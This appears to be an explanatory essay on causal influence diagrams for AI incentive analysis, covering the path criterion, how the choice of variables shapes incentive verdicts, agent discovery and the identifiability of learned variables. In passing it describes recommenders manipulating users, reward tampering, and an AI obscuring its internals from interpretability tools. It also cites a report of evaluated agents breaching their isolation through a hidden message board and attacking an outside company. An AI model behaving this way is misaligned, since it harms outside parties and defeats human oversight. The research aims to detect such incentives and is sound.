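# Learning the variables for incentive analysis in open-ended environments

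## Incentive diagrams and the variables they take as given

Incentive analysis is used to work out what an AI agent would gain by influencing in its environment, given its objective, preferably before deployment. The usual tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph with a node for each variable the analyst thinks relevant and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. An analyst can often tell from the arrows alone that an agent has no reason to, for example, manipulate its users or interfere with its off switch.

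Someone has to choose the nodes of an incentive diagram before it can be drawn. This is fairly easy for a small system that its designers understand well, but much harder for an agent working across the open internet, so researchers have reason to ask whether an algorithm could find the variables in raw data instead. How the diagrams use their variables determines what such an algorithm would have to produce.

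### A recommender in three variables

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses the example of an algorithm that recommends posts to a user. Its designers want it to get clicks by matching posts to the user's interests, not by showing polarising posts to make the user's clicks more predictable. The simplest version of the example has three variables: the posts (political or apolitical), the user's opinion, and the clicks. Posts affect opinion, and both affect clicks.

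A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms represent whatever the modeller has left out. They must be independent of one another, which constrains the choice of variables. If an outside event such as an election affects both the user's opinion and the user's clicking, the modeller has to include it as a variable. A variable also cannot be one of its own causes, even indirectly.

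An intervention replaces the function that sets one variable and leaves the other functions unchanged. For example, setting the user's opinion to "calm", written $do(O = \text{calm})$, replaces the function from posts to opinion with a constant. Clicks still respond to posts and opinion in the same way. Selecting users who happen to be calm is different, because those users may well have seen different posts from other users.

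A causal influence diagram is a causal graph whose nodes are decisions, utilities and ordinary environment variables. Here the posts are the decision, the clicks are the utility, and the opinion is an ordinary variable. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe when it chooses. The decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule for choosing posts given those observations. The policy and the functions for all the other variables turn the diagram into a standard structural causal model, in which questions about interventions have definite answers.

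Safety researchers adopted the notation early and still use it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the leading proposals for safe advanced AI as diagrams so that readers can compare their objectives and causal assumptions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same notation to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

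### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the influence of its decision on that variable changes the agent's expected utility. This is hard to make exact because a decision usually affects utility in several ways at once. For example, the political posts a recommender shows may earn clicks because they are interesting and also because they change the reader's opinions. Only the clicks that come from changed opinions are relevant to whether the recommender gains from influencing opinion.

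Everitt and colleagues separate the routes with a nested counterfactual, which is one hypothetical inside another. For a recommender that shows political posts, the first step is to work out what opinion the user would have had after apolitical posts. The second is to work out how many clicks the political posts would have earned from a user with that opinion. The alternative decision therefore affects clicks only through opinion.

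In symbols, let $d$ be an alternative decision and $X_d$ the value that variable $X$ would have had under it. Write $U$ for total utility as things actually run, $U_{X_d}$ for total utility when $X$ takes that value and everything else runs as usual, and $s$ for what the agent sees when it decides. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, whichever optimal policy the agent follows, some decision $d$ gives

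$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid s] \neq \mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid s].$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that political posts agitate the user and apolitical posts leave the user calm. An agitated user clicks six out of ten political posts. A calm user clicks three out of ten political posts and four out of ten apolitical ones. The best policy is to show political posts, which get six clicks. If the user saw political posts but held the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced, the clicks would fall to three. The two sides of the formula therefore differ, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

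In a post for the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the same idea by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through the variable in question and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the choice made with the first copy matters to the agent's utility.

A variable that every optimal policy changes but that does not affect utility carries no instrumental control incentive, because the change is a side effect. A variable that the agent would benefit from setting but cannot influence also carries no such incentive. In a fuller version of the recommender diagram, the user's initial opinions also affect clicks, so the recommender would gain if it could choose them, but no post can change what the user thought beforehand. An instrumental control incentive also differs from intention, which *The Reasons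 that Agents Act* (2024) ties to an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. The incentive concerns what an optimal policy stands to gain or lose from controlling the variable.

### Reading the incentive off the graph

The formula requires the functions, which analysts seldom have, but the main result on the incentive uses only the arrows. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one set of functions consistent with the arrows produces it.

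The "only if" half makes the criterion sound, meaning that without such a path there is no incentive, whatever the functions are. If no path runs from the decision to the variable, the variable has the same value under every decision, so swapping in $X_d$ changes nothing. If no path runs from the variable to utility, the swap may change the variable but cannot change utility. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal.

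The "if" half makes the criterion complete, and its proof is by construction. Take any path from the decision through the variable to utility. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later node on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The best decision is then 1, which yields a utility of 1. If the variable instead took the value it would have had under decision 0, utility would drop to 0. So whenever the path exists, the incentive is present in some model compatible with the diagram, and no test that uses only the graph can rule it out.

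If the graph has no path, there is no incentive under any set of functions, whereas a path shows only that an incentive is possible. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that a graph can likewise overestimate the related incentives it studies. It also cites a known result that variables which a graph allows to be dependent are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and expects something similar to hold for incentives. Even when an incentive exists, the graph doesn't show how strong it is, so a recommender that gains one click in a million by shifting opinions gets the same verdict as one that relies on outrage for most of its clicks.

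The guarantee is the useful part for a designer, and *Agent Incentives* proposes a redesign to achieve it. The redesign rewards the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. This removes the path from posts through changed opinion to utility. A path through predicted clicks remains, so the recommender still has reason to deliver posts the user would like. According to the paper, the model has to predict what the original user would click. If its training data come from users whom earlier posts had already changed, the unwanted influence returns. The paper suggests training the model on posts offered one at a time.

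The theorem covers one decision by one agent, but most agents of interest make many decisions. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two workarounds. An analyst can hold all but one decision fixed, which is unrealistic when the other policies would adapt. The analyst can also treat a whole policy as a single decision, but this works only when there is one agent, and it no longer shows which of the agent's decisions an incentive belongs to. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) established the first complete criterion for several decisions, but that criterion covers only whether an agent would gain by observing a variable. The paper left instrumental control incentives to future work.

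### What the analyst has to supply

The proofs take the variables and arrows as given. The analyst supplies both, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the analyst's diagram. The reassuring conclusion about the redesigned recommender depends on there being no arrow from changed opinion to predicted clicks. If that arrow exists in reality and the analyst has left it out, the conclusion is wrong even though the theorem is still true. Checking the diagram against observed behaviour will not always reveal the mistake, because two diagrams of the same system can both fit all the data but imply different incentives.

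Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the causal relationships between variables "must be known" and that causal diagrams "struggle to express dynamically changing causal relationships". The 2019 paper lists the same two limitations. Its example of the second is a case where the outcome at one node determines the structure of another part of the graph. It suggests using decision trees for such cases, although they are less compact.

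Papers on incentive diagrams partly answer the demand for causal knowledge by pointing out that many causal relationships follow directly from how engineers design an agent and its objective. This is true of some arrows. For example, engineers decide whether the reward comes from real or predicted clicks, so they know that part of the structure. But engineers don't design the user, and the arrows into and out of the user's opinion matter most for manipulation. The 2019 paper adds that where the structure is uncertain, the analysis is simple enough to repeat for several candidate structures. Repeating it helps if the right structure is among the candidates.

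Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue that most types of incentive are impossible to infer without a causal model, so doing without one does not solve the problem either.

### Environments that nobody can list

The variables for an incentive diagram are hardest to list in an open-ended environment. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, complain that "open-ended" has no coherent definition. They say that in recent attempts at a definition, an environment counts as open-ended if an agent in it keeps producing things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. They propose instead that an environment is open-ended if an agent can keep acquiring, at a steady rate, information that it needs for higher reward.

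Incentive analysis needs a different definition, under which an environment is open-ended if nobody can list in advance all the kinds of things that may matter in it. Zhu and Van Roy's own example meets their definition but not this one. In it, an agent picks any finite selection from an infinite row of items, each with its own unknown payoff. There is always more to learn, so the environment is open-ended in their sense. But the items are all of one kind, so an analyst would know what sort of node to draw for them.

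A system can be complex even when all its variables are specified in advance. Chess is complicated, but its pieces, squares and moves are all in the rulebook. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) make the same distinction between closed systems, which can be complex, and open-ended ones, which leave room for true novelty. They hold that humans cope with open-endedness by building new causal models on the spot when a situation calls for one. They also cite an axiomatic treatment of causal reasoning with an unknown number of variables. This is a start on the formal theory, but reasoning about how many variables there might be is still some way from finding out what they are.

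*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents in a security evaluation communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. A later attack on an outside company seemed to stem mainly from a wish to understand how the scorer worked. An influence diagram drawn beforehand would probably have included a node for the score but none for the message board.

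The path criterion would then have yielded no result for the board. An analyst who trusted that the agents were isolated might also have left out the arrows that ran through the board, from one agent's actions to what another agent knew, and some results for the listed variables would then have been wrong.

### Learning the variables instead

One response is to let the agent draw the diagram and revise it as it works. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a language model build a causal influence diagram from its task instructions, consult it before acting, and add or change nodes as it meets new information. On a benchmark of risky coding tasks, an agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model, refused 47% of the tasks with this method and 31% with an ordinary safety prompt.

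That is a real gain, and the nodes no longer have to be specified at the start. But the automatic check covers only the diagrams' form, such as whether the arrows form a cycle, and the benchmark scores measure what the agent did. Neither shows that the variables or the arrows were right. The nodes are also still verbal descriptions, and a language model supplies them much as a human analyst would, so a node for a message board, for example, appears only if the model mentions it.

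Learning the variables, in the stricter sense, starts from low-level data such as pixels or server logs. An algorithm searches for functions of the data, and each function's output becomes a node in the causal model. The user's opinion might then be a function of thousands of clicks and comments, and it might have no name. This goes beyond causal discovery, which looks for the arrows between variables that somebody has already chosen.

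Learned variables are useful for incentive analysis only if an analyst who applies the definition or the path criterion to the learned diagram would reach the conclusion that the real causal structure supports. A variable can compress or predict the data well without meeting this requirement.

Two lines of research offer candidate variables. Causal representation learning assumes that hidden causal variables generated the data through an unknown mixing function, and studies when the data are enough to recover those variables, in which case they are called identifiable. Work on natural abstractions starts from the hypothesis that the world has low-dimensional summaries that many kinds of mind will learn and use, and aims to define them exactly. Its most precise definition uses hidden variables called natural latents.

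## How the choice of variables changes the verdict

Two analysts can draw accurate diagrams of the same system and still disagree about its incentives because they chose different variables. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether incentive analysis was reliable, since an apparently reasonable diagram of a common learning system leads to the wrong conclusion. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) report and answer this objection in *Discovering Agents*.

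### An actor and a critic

The system is an actor-critic algorithm, a standard design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each possible action would bring, and the actor chooses an action according to those estimates. The paper's version has a single step and six variables:

- $A$, the actor's action
- $Q$, the critic's estimates, with one number for each possible action
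- $S$, the state of the environment after the action
- $R$, the reward, which depends on the state
- $Y = Q(A)$, the critic's estimate for the action taken, which is the actor's utility
- $W = -(R - Y)^2$, the critic's utility, which is highest when the estimate matches the reward

Arrows run from action to state to reward to $W$. Arrows also run from $A$ and $Q$ to $Y$, and from $Y$ to $W$. No arrow runs from $Q$ to $A$, because the critic influences the actor by shaping its policy, not by sending it an observation during the step.

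In the diagram behind Christiano's objection, the critic is the only agent and the action is an ordinary variable, so the only path from the critic's decision to its utility runs from $Q$ through $Y$ to $W$. State and reward are not on that path, so the path criterion implies that the system has no instrumental control incentive on either. Kenton and colleagues reject this conclusion because in any practical sense an actor-critic system is trying to influence both.

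Suppose the actor can press a left button, which brings a reward of 1, or a right button, which brings 3. The critic learns both rewards, and the actor presses the right button. If an engineer then raises the left button's reward to 5, the critic learns the new value and the actor switches to the left button. The pair's behaviour follows the reward, although neither the actor nor the critic has the reward as its utility.

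### Finding the second agent

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. To test for this, they give every variable a second node for its mechanism, the function that sets the variable from its direct causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's policy. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, and checks whether a policy changes in response.

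In one of the paper's examples, a mouse steps left or right on ice, with cheese probably on the right. If the ice usually carries the mouse the way it steps, the mouse steps right. If the mouse knows that the ice usually carries it the other way, it steps left. This adaptation is evidence that the step is a decision. In a further experiment, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. The cheese is the utility, because getting it leads to nothing further in the diagram and the mouse still adapts when the cheese moves.

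In the button example, the critic's estimates respond to the rewiring. If the engineer freezes those estimates at 1 and 3, the actor keeps pressing the right button despite the rewiring. But the actor does respond to changes in the estimates, so both the actor and the critic adapt. The correct six-variable diagram therefore has two agents, the actor with utility $Y$ and the critic with utility $W$. Christiano's diagram labelled a decision as an ordinary variable, which is a kind of mistake that an experiment can reveal.

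Correcting the label still does not produce the right verdict. The path criterion covers a single agent, and Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that applying it to each agent separately still shows no incentive on the state. The actor's choice affects the state, but the actor's utility doesn't depend on the state. The critic's utility does, but no arrow leads from the critic's estimates to the state. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts need a new multi-agent incentive concept that captures the influence the actor and critic exert together.

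In a simpler diagram, the analyst removes every variable except the action (the decision), the state and the reward (the utility). A path now runs from the action through the state to the reward, so the criterion gives the expected answer, an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward.

### When a coarser diagram is legitimate

Kenton and colleagues say the three-variable diagram describes the same system accurately but in less detail. In a later paper, Jørgensen and colleagues say that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for this claim, and they supply a proof.

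The proof tests whether the coarse model is consistent with the detailed one. When a change to the detailed model's mechanisms, such as the rewired button, has a translation in the coarse model, both models must give the same probabilities for the action, state and reward after the change. A stronger version of the test also requires every possible setting of the coarse mechanisms to correspond to some change in the detailed model. The three-variable diagram passes the stronger version, and its single agent maximises the reward.

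Other mergers do worse. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much to pollute, and tried to treat each country as one agent with its own preferences. They altered the citizens' preferences, trained a neural network to translate those changes into changes in the countries' preferences, and compared the predicted pollution with the actual pollution. Relative to a baseline that predicted no change, the error was 95% lower under a voting rule that charges people for the effect of their votes on others, 89% lower under median voting, and 9% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

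The last result doesn't prove that no translation exists, since the network may have failed to find one. But the simulation shows that whether "the country" works as an agent depends on what goes on inside it. The same applies to an actor-critic system or a group of AI agents. An analyst who starts with the coarse variables has no detailed model to check them against.

### One recommender diagram, two verdicts

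*Discovering Agents* gives a second case, in which the verdict changes even though the variables and arrows stay the same. The case is the redesigned recommender from *Agent Incentives*, whose reward is the number of clicks that a model of the user predicts. The diagram contains the user's initial opinion, the model of that opinion, the recommended posts, the user's opinion after seeing them, and the predicted clicks. No arrow runs from the later opinion to the predicted clicks, so by the criterion the recommender has no incentive to change the user's opinion.

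*Agent Incentives* warned that training data from users whom earlier posts had already changed would bring the unwanted influence back. Kenton and colleagues show that the diagram can't reveal whether this has happened, because the arrows among its five variables are the same either way. If engineers train the model on past clicks, as they commonly do, users' reactions to posts affect the data, the data affect the function that predicts clicks, and the recommender adapts its policy to that function. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the recommender is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. If the engineers instead obtain the predictions by a procedure that users' reactions don't affect, this sequence of effects doesn't occur.

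In the simple recommender example, which uses invented numbers, the recommender's behaviour depends on which model it uses. Suppose every user starts calm. A model trained on click logs learns that these users click six out of ten political posts, which agitate them before they click, and four out of ten apolitical ones. The recommender therefore shows political posts. A model that predicts clicks for a user who stays calm gives three out of ten for political posts and four out of ten for apolitical ones, so the recommender shows apolitical posts.

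Kenton and colleagues think *Agent Incentives* probably intended the safe procedure, but they say the case casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis and on the papers that apply it. They propose trusting the analysis only when the mechanism of every non-decision variable is unresponsive to the other mechanisms. This is a form of the independent mechanisms assumption, which often fails when agents are involved. To check the condition, an analyst needs to know how the predictor was made, which the original five variables don't include.

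### Decisions and utilities depend on the other variables

Kenton and colleagues also point out that whether their method classifies a node as a decision, a utility or an ordinary variable depends on which other variables are in the diagram. They call this the "relativism of variable types". In their example, a designer's blueprint determines what thermometer gets built, which determines whether its readings are correct. Three modellers each include different variables in their diagrams of this process.

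| Variables included | Decision | Utility | Ordinary variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness | Thermometer |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness | None |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer | None |

If people began measuring temperature on a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint. A modeller who left out the blueprint would see only that a different thermometer was built, and so would classify the thermometer as the decision. This doesn't contradict the first classification, because the thermometer's mechanism means something different in the two diagrams. It is the way a blueprint becomes a thermometer in the first, and just the distribution of thermometers that get built in the second.

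If a modeller omits a utility from the diagram, the method labels its direct causes as utilities instead. It likewise labels the direct effects of an omitted decision as decisions. This matters for safety because it can make a means look like an end. For example, an analyst who studied a recommender without recording clicks might conclude that it valued agitated users for their own sake. The method can also miss an agent completely, since it identifies a decision only when the diagram contains the agent's utility or something on the path to it.

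Adding variables can also reveal an incentive. In the basic diagram of reinforcement learning that Everitt and colleagues drew in 2019, the reward function is fixed, so the agent has no node through which to tamper with it. They then add a node for the reward function at each time step, because a physical, modifiable system computes the reward. The new diagram shows an incentive to influence the reward function.

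The choice of decision variable also matters for proposals to read an AI system's internal workings. In a post on reward hacking, Ward, Everitt and colleagues consider a person who gives an AI system feedback using a tool that interprets its neural network. If the decision is the network's internals, a path runs from the decision through the interpretation to the feedback, so the system has an incentive to obscure what it is doing. If the decision is the system's outward behaviour, the interpretation is not on the path from decision to feedback, and the diagram shows no such incentive. Ward and colleagues argue that the internals are the decision, because retraining under a different feedback policy would change the internals but not the way behaviour follows from them. They add that this holds only relative to their chosen set of variables.

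MacDermott, Fox and colleagues make the same qualification about agency itself in *Agency from a causal perspective*. Their example is a man who decides whether to water his lawn. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a diagram that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement about whether a system has agency depends on a reference frame, which includes a set of causal variables, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Their argument about causal variables relies on *Discovering Agents*. They claim that in some cases a system counts as an agent under one plausible set of variables but not under another.

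This shows that the verdict depends on the choice of variables, but not that all choices are equally good. The consistency test rules out some coarse descriptions. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that merging variables whose mechanisms never respond to anything cannot create an agent, except a trivial one that never adapts. The proof assumes that the coarse model passes the stronger consistency test and keeps all the detail about the merged variable's direct causes. Abel and colleagues leave open how to select a frame, but mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle.

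### Advice on choosing variables

The method in *Discovering Agents* starts with a list of variables, so it can't choose them. Its first algorithm takes the results of experiments on the listed variables and their mechanisms. For each pair, it holds everything else fixed, varies one and draws an arrow if the other changes. It also marks the responses that indicate an agent's final goals, and a second algorithm uses those marks to label decisions and utilities.

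Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any way they like. Experimenters can do this in a software simulation, but they can't make a real user's opinions respond to posts in whatever way an experiment requires. The algorithms can also fail when two agents share a utility. In one of the paper's examples, they identify a person and a robot assistant with the same goal as a single agent.

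For the choice of variables, the paper offers advice instead of an algorithm:

- Variables should represent things the analyst is concerned with, either because an agent could exert influence through them or because they are valuable in themselves.
- It should be clear how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it, and the same goes for its mechanism.
- The possible values of a variable should cover every outcome, and no two of them should be able to occur together.
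- Variables should be logically independent, so that a value of one never rules out a value of another by definition.

The paper also tells modellers to keep variables separate from mechanisms and warns that the level of detail may affect whether the method discovers an agent.

Most of this advice would carry over to learned variables. For example, an algorithm could reject a pair of logically dependent candidates. The requirement of a clear way to intervene is harder to apply, because an analyst may be able to compute a variable from pixels or logs without knowing how to set it. The first item is the least helpful in an open-ended environment, because it depends on the analyst already knowing what to be concerned about.

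Requiring variables to be logically independent causes difficulties even in ordinary diagrams. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine two agents, one who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and one who wants as few as possible. If each agent's utility had its own node, the two nodes would be linked by definition rather than by cause. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore treat a utility as a function of the variables and do not give it a node.

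### Variables as a reference frame

One objection to incentive diagrams is that people divide the same system into boxes differently, so two diagrams may be hard to compare, and that much of the information about an AI system is inside the boxes anyway. A commenter on Hammond, Everitt and colleagues' *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, a post that defines causes by what would happen under interventions, made a related point. The commenter argued that something has to decide how to divide the world into parts, and that an AI system may not do it the way humans do.

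Tom Everitt replied that the variables act as a reference frame. Each one needs a well-defined way to set it and a well-defined way to measure it that all observers would agree on. Everitt said that causality is then "an objective property of the universe". The results will follow the same probabilities no matter who sets the variables and takes the measurements.

This is a good answer to the worry that causal claims are just a matter of opinion, and it also applies to Christiano's diagram. Given the six variables, it is a fact that the actor adapts to the critic, and anyone who ran the experiment would find this.

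But the reply leaves the choice of variables open, and incentive verdicts depend on that choice. An engineer can measure and set the action, state and reward in both the six-variable diagram and the three-variable one, and the arrows in both are correct. Yet the state meets the path criterion for an incentive in the smaller diagram, but not in the larger one when the criterion is applied to each agent separately. The first result is about the system as a whole, and the second is about its separate parts. Somebody still has to decide which of these matters for safety, because the causal facts don't settle it.

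The reader answered that a frame is still a subjective way of viewing the world, even if most people share it. In the reader's example, a sprinkler has a sensor that should turn it on only when there is a violet cube on the lawn. Someone puts down a cube painted in a fine mixture of red and blue, which looks violet to a person but doesn't trigger the sensor, so the grass dies. Everitt agreed that causality depends on the frame. Everitt thought the person and the sensor were measuring different variables because they used different measurement procedures.

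A learned variable could go wrong in the same way. An analyst might label a function of click data "the user is calm" because it matched their own judgement in every case checked. The two might still differ once a recommender began to produce unfamiliar behaviour. A diagram could then correctly show no incentive on the learned variable while the recommender had an incentive to change the user's actual mood.

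The reader thought that observers could count on sharing a frame only if something like the natural abstraction hypothesis were true. Everitt thought the problem was manageable in practice if people test their sensors and check that they use words in the same way, but said it might become serious with superintelligent systems. Everitt also correctly pointed out that natural language has the same problem, so causal models are no worse off. But designers want more from an incentive diagram than they usually want from a sentence, because they want it to guarantee that an agent has no reason to influence something. That guarantee covers only what the diagram's variables measure.

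## Recovering hidden variables from data, and which incentive verdicts survive

An analyst can check a learned variable against their own judgement many times and still not know what it measures. Researchers in causal representation learning look for conditions under which they can prove that every model that fits the data contains the same hidden variables. When they succeed, the analyst knows how the learned diagram relates to the true one and can work out which incentive verdicts carry over.

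### The mixing problem

Let $Z = (Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$ be hidden causal variables, such as the quality of a post and the opinion of a user, linked by a structural causal model. The analyst observes only low-level data $X = f(Z)$, such as server logs, and does not know the mixing function $f$. Most results assume that $f$ is smooth and invertible, so two different hidden states never produce the same data. The algorithm finds a function $h$, which gives the learned variables $\hat{Z} = h(X)$.

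Ideally $h$ would undo $f$, but other functions may fit the data just as well. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameter settings always give different distributions of data. They illustrate failure with a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so with enough tosses we can estimate the ratio very precisely, but no number of tosses and no algorithm can separate $\mu$ from $\sigma$.

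### Why observation alone is not enough

The same thing happens with hidden variables. Suppose $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution. Their joint density is proportional to $\exp(-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2)$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$Z_1' = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad Z_2' = \frac{Z_1 - Z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

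Rotation preserves distance, so the new variables are also independent standard Gaussians. The data are also a function of the new pair, because a different mixing function can rotate the pair back and then apply $f$. An algorithm that receives only $X$ therefore cannot determine which pair is the original. If $Z_1$ was quality and $Z_2$ was opinion, each rotated variable mixes the two equally.

Statisticians can rule out the rotation if the mixing is linear and the hidden variables are not Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square whose sides are parallel to the axes, and a rotation would tilt those sides. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of asymmetry to recover independent hidden variables up to their order and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the underlying proof to the 1950s.

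The problem returns in a worse form when the mixing function is unrestricted. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are then always infinitely many solutions, whether or not the variables are Gaussian. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains the construction behind this result, which takes any two random variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ and yields a function $g(x_1, x_2)$ that is independent of $x_1$. For example, if $x_1$ is height and $x_2$ is weight, $g$ can be a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. This percentile carries no information about height, so the two are independent components. But weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight are also independent components. If independence were the only criterion, any observed variable could therefore be mistaken for a hidden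 one.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version aimed at modern machine learning. Given two or more independent hidden factors, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the factors' distribution unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods designed to separate the factors. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the good models seemed impossible to identify without the true labels. Locatello and colleagues think the task may still be possible, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but researchers have to state what structure they are assuming.

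*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) describes a further false solution that is possible when hidden variables cause one another. Every variable can be traced back through its causes to noise terms, so the data are a function of those terms alone. A model that treats the noise terms as the hidden variables therefore fits the data as well as the true model, but its graph has no arrows because the noise terms are independent.

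This mistake is dangerous for incentive analysis. In an invented example, a recommender chooses $D = 0$ or $D = 1$, the user's opinion is $O = D + N$, where $N$ is the user's mood beforehand, and the clicks are $U = O$. Choosing 1 gains a click only by shifting the user's opinion, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on $O$. An algorithm that returned $N$ in place of $O$ could still account for all the data. In its diagram, clicks would depend directly on the decision and on $N$, with no arrow from the decision to $N$. By the path criterion, there would then be no such incentive on any ordinary variable.

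### How closely data can fix the variables

Identifiability theorems differ in how much ambiguity they leave. Four levels matter here:

- Relabelling and rescaling: $\hat{Z}_i = \psi_i(Z_{\pi(i)})$, where $\pi$ is an unknown reordering and each $\psi_i$ is an unknown one-to-one function. Every learned variable contains exactly one hidden variable, in unknown units.
- Mixing with surrounding parents: each learned variable is a function of one hidden variable and some of its direct causes, namely those that also directly cause every one of its children.
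- Mixing with ancestors: each learned variable may also contain any of the direct or indirect causes of its hidden variable.
- Recovery in blocks: $\hat{Z}_{B} = \Psi(Z_{B'})$, where $B$ and $B'$ are matching groups of variables and $\Psi$ is one-to-one. The algorithm finds which variables belong together but not how to divide them.

In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the formulas for variable-by-variable and block recovery. They consider block recovery weaker but often more realistic.

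With continuous variables and no restrictions on the functions involved, the data cannot determine the hidden variables' labels or scales. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that for any intervention on the true variables, some intervention on the relabelled and rescaled ones changes the same number of variables and produces the same data. Such experiments therefore cannot show whether a hidden temperature is in Celsius, Fahrenheit or cubed Fahrenheit.

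### Experiments on each hidden variable

Researchers avoid the impossibility results by using several data sets, usually called environments, which share a mixing function but differ because of interventions on some hidden variables. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, though the variable may still vary at random. A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes and may leave some of the dependence in place.

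*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) solves the case where the hidden variables depend linearly on one another and the observed data are a linear mixture of them. One environment without interventions, plus one for each hidden variable with a perfect intervention on that variable, is enough to recover the graph and the variables, even if it isn't known beforehand which variable each intervention targets. With soft interventions, the same number of environments is enough to recover only which variables are ancestors of which.

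Fewer environments can fail, as a small example from the same paper demonstrates. In one model, $Z_1 = -Z_2 + \varepsilon_1$, where $\varepsilon_1$ is noise, and the data are

$$X_1 = -2Z_1 + 2Z_2, \qquad X_2 = 2Z_1 - Z_2.$$

In a rival model, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent and the data are

$$X_1 = -2Z_1 + 4Z_2, \qquad X_2 = 2Z_1 - 3Z_2.$$

All noise is Gaussian, with variance 1. Substituting the first equation for $Z_1$ turns one model into the other, so they fit equally well. An intervention that cuts the variance of $Z_2$ to a quarter doesn't distinguish them, because the variance of $X_1$ falls from 20 to 8 in both models and the other statistics also match. A perfect intervention on $Z_1$ would distinguish them, because it would remove a dependence that only the first model has.

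*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the one-intervention-per-variable result to systems with more hidden variables than observed ones. Covariances are not enough in that case, and the proof requires non-Gaussian noise.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues do not assume any linearity. For two hidden variables, their result requires an environment without interventions, one perfect intervention on each variable, and a condition that excludes finely tuned coincidences. For more than two, it requires two different perfect interventions on each variable. The analyst must know the number of variables and which pairs of environments intervene on the same variable, but not which variable that is.

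The proof compares the two environments in a pair. Suppose both have an intervention on $Z_1$, and ask how common a particular log entry $x$ is in each. The probability density of a hidden state is a product with one factor for each variable. Every factor except that of $Z_1$ is the same in both environments, and the mixing function distorts both densities in the same way. Dividing one density by the other cancels all of this:

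$$\frac{p'(x)}{p''(x)} = \frac{p_1'(z_1)}{p_1''(z_1)}.$$

The left side involves only the data, and the right side depends only on $z_1$. If the interventions give $Z_1$ a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in both environments, with mean 1 in one and mean 0 in the other, the logarithm of the ratio is $z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is the hidden variable up to a constant.

An alternative representation that meets the same assumptions must also express this ratio through a single variable, $\hat{Z}_1$. The ratio therefore stays the same when the alternative's other variables change and $\hat{Z}_1$ is fixed. If the ratio always rises or always falls with $z_1$, then $z_1$ must stay the same too. So $Z_1$ is a function of $\hat{Z}_1$ alone, and repeating the argument for each pair recovers all the variables up to order and scale.

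The theorem requires pairs because, without an intervention, the factor for a variable that has causes also depends on those causes. Dividing by that factor would leave the causes in the ratio.

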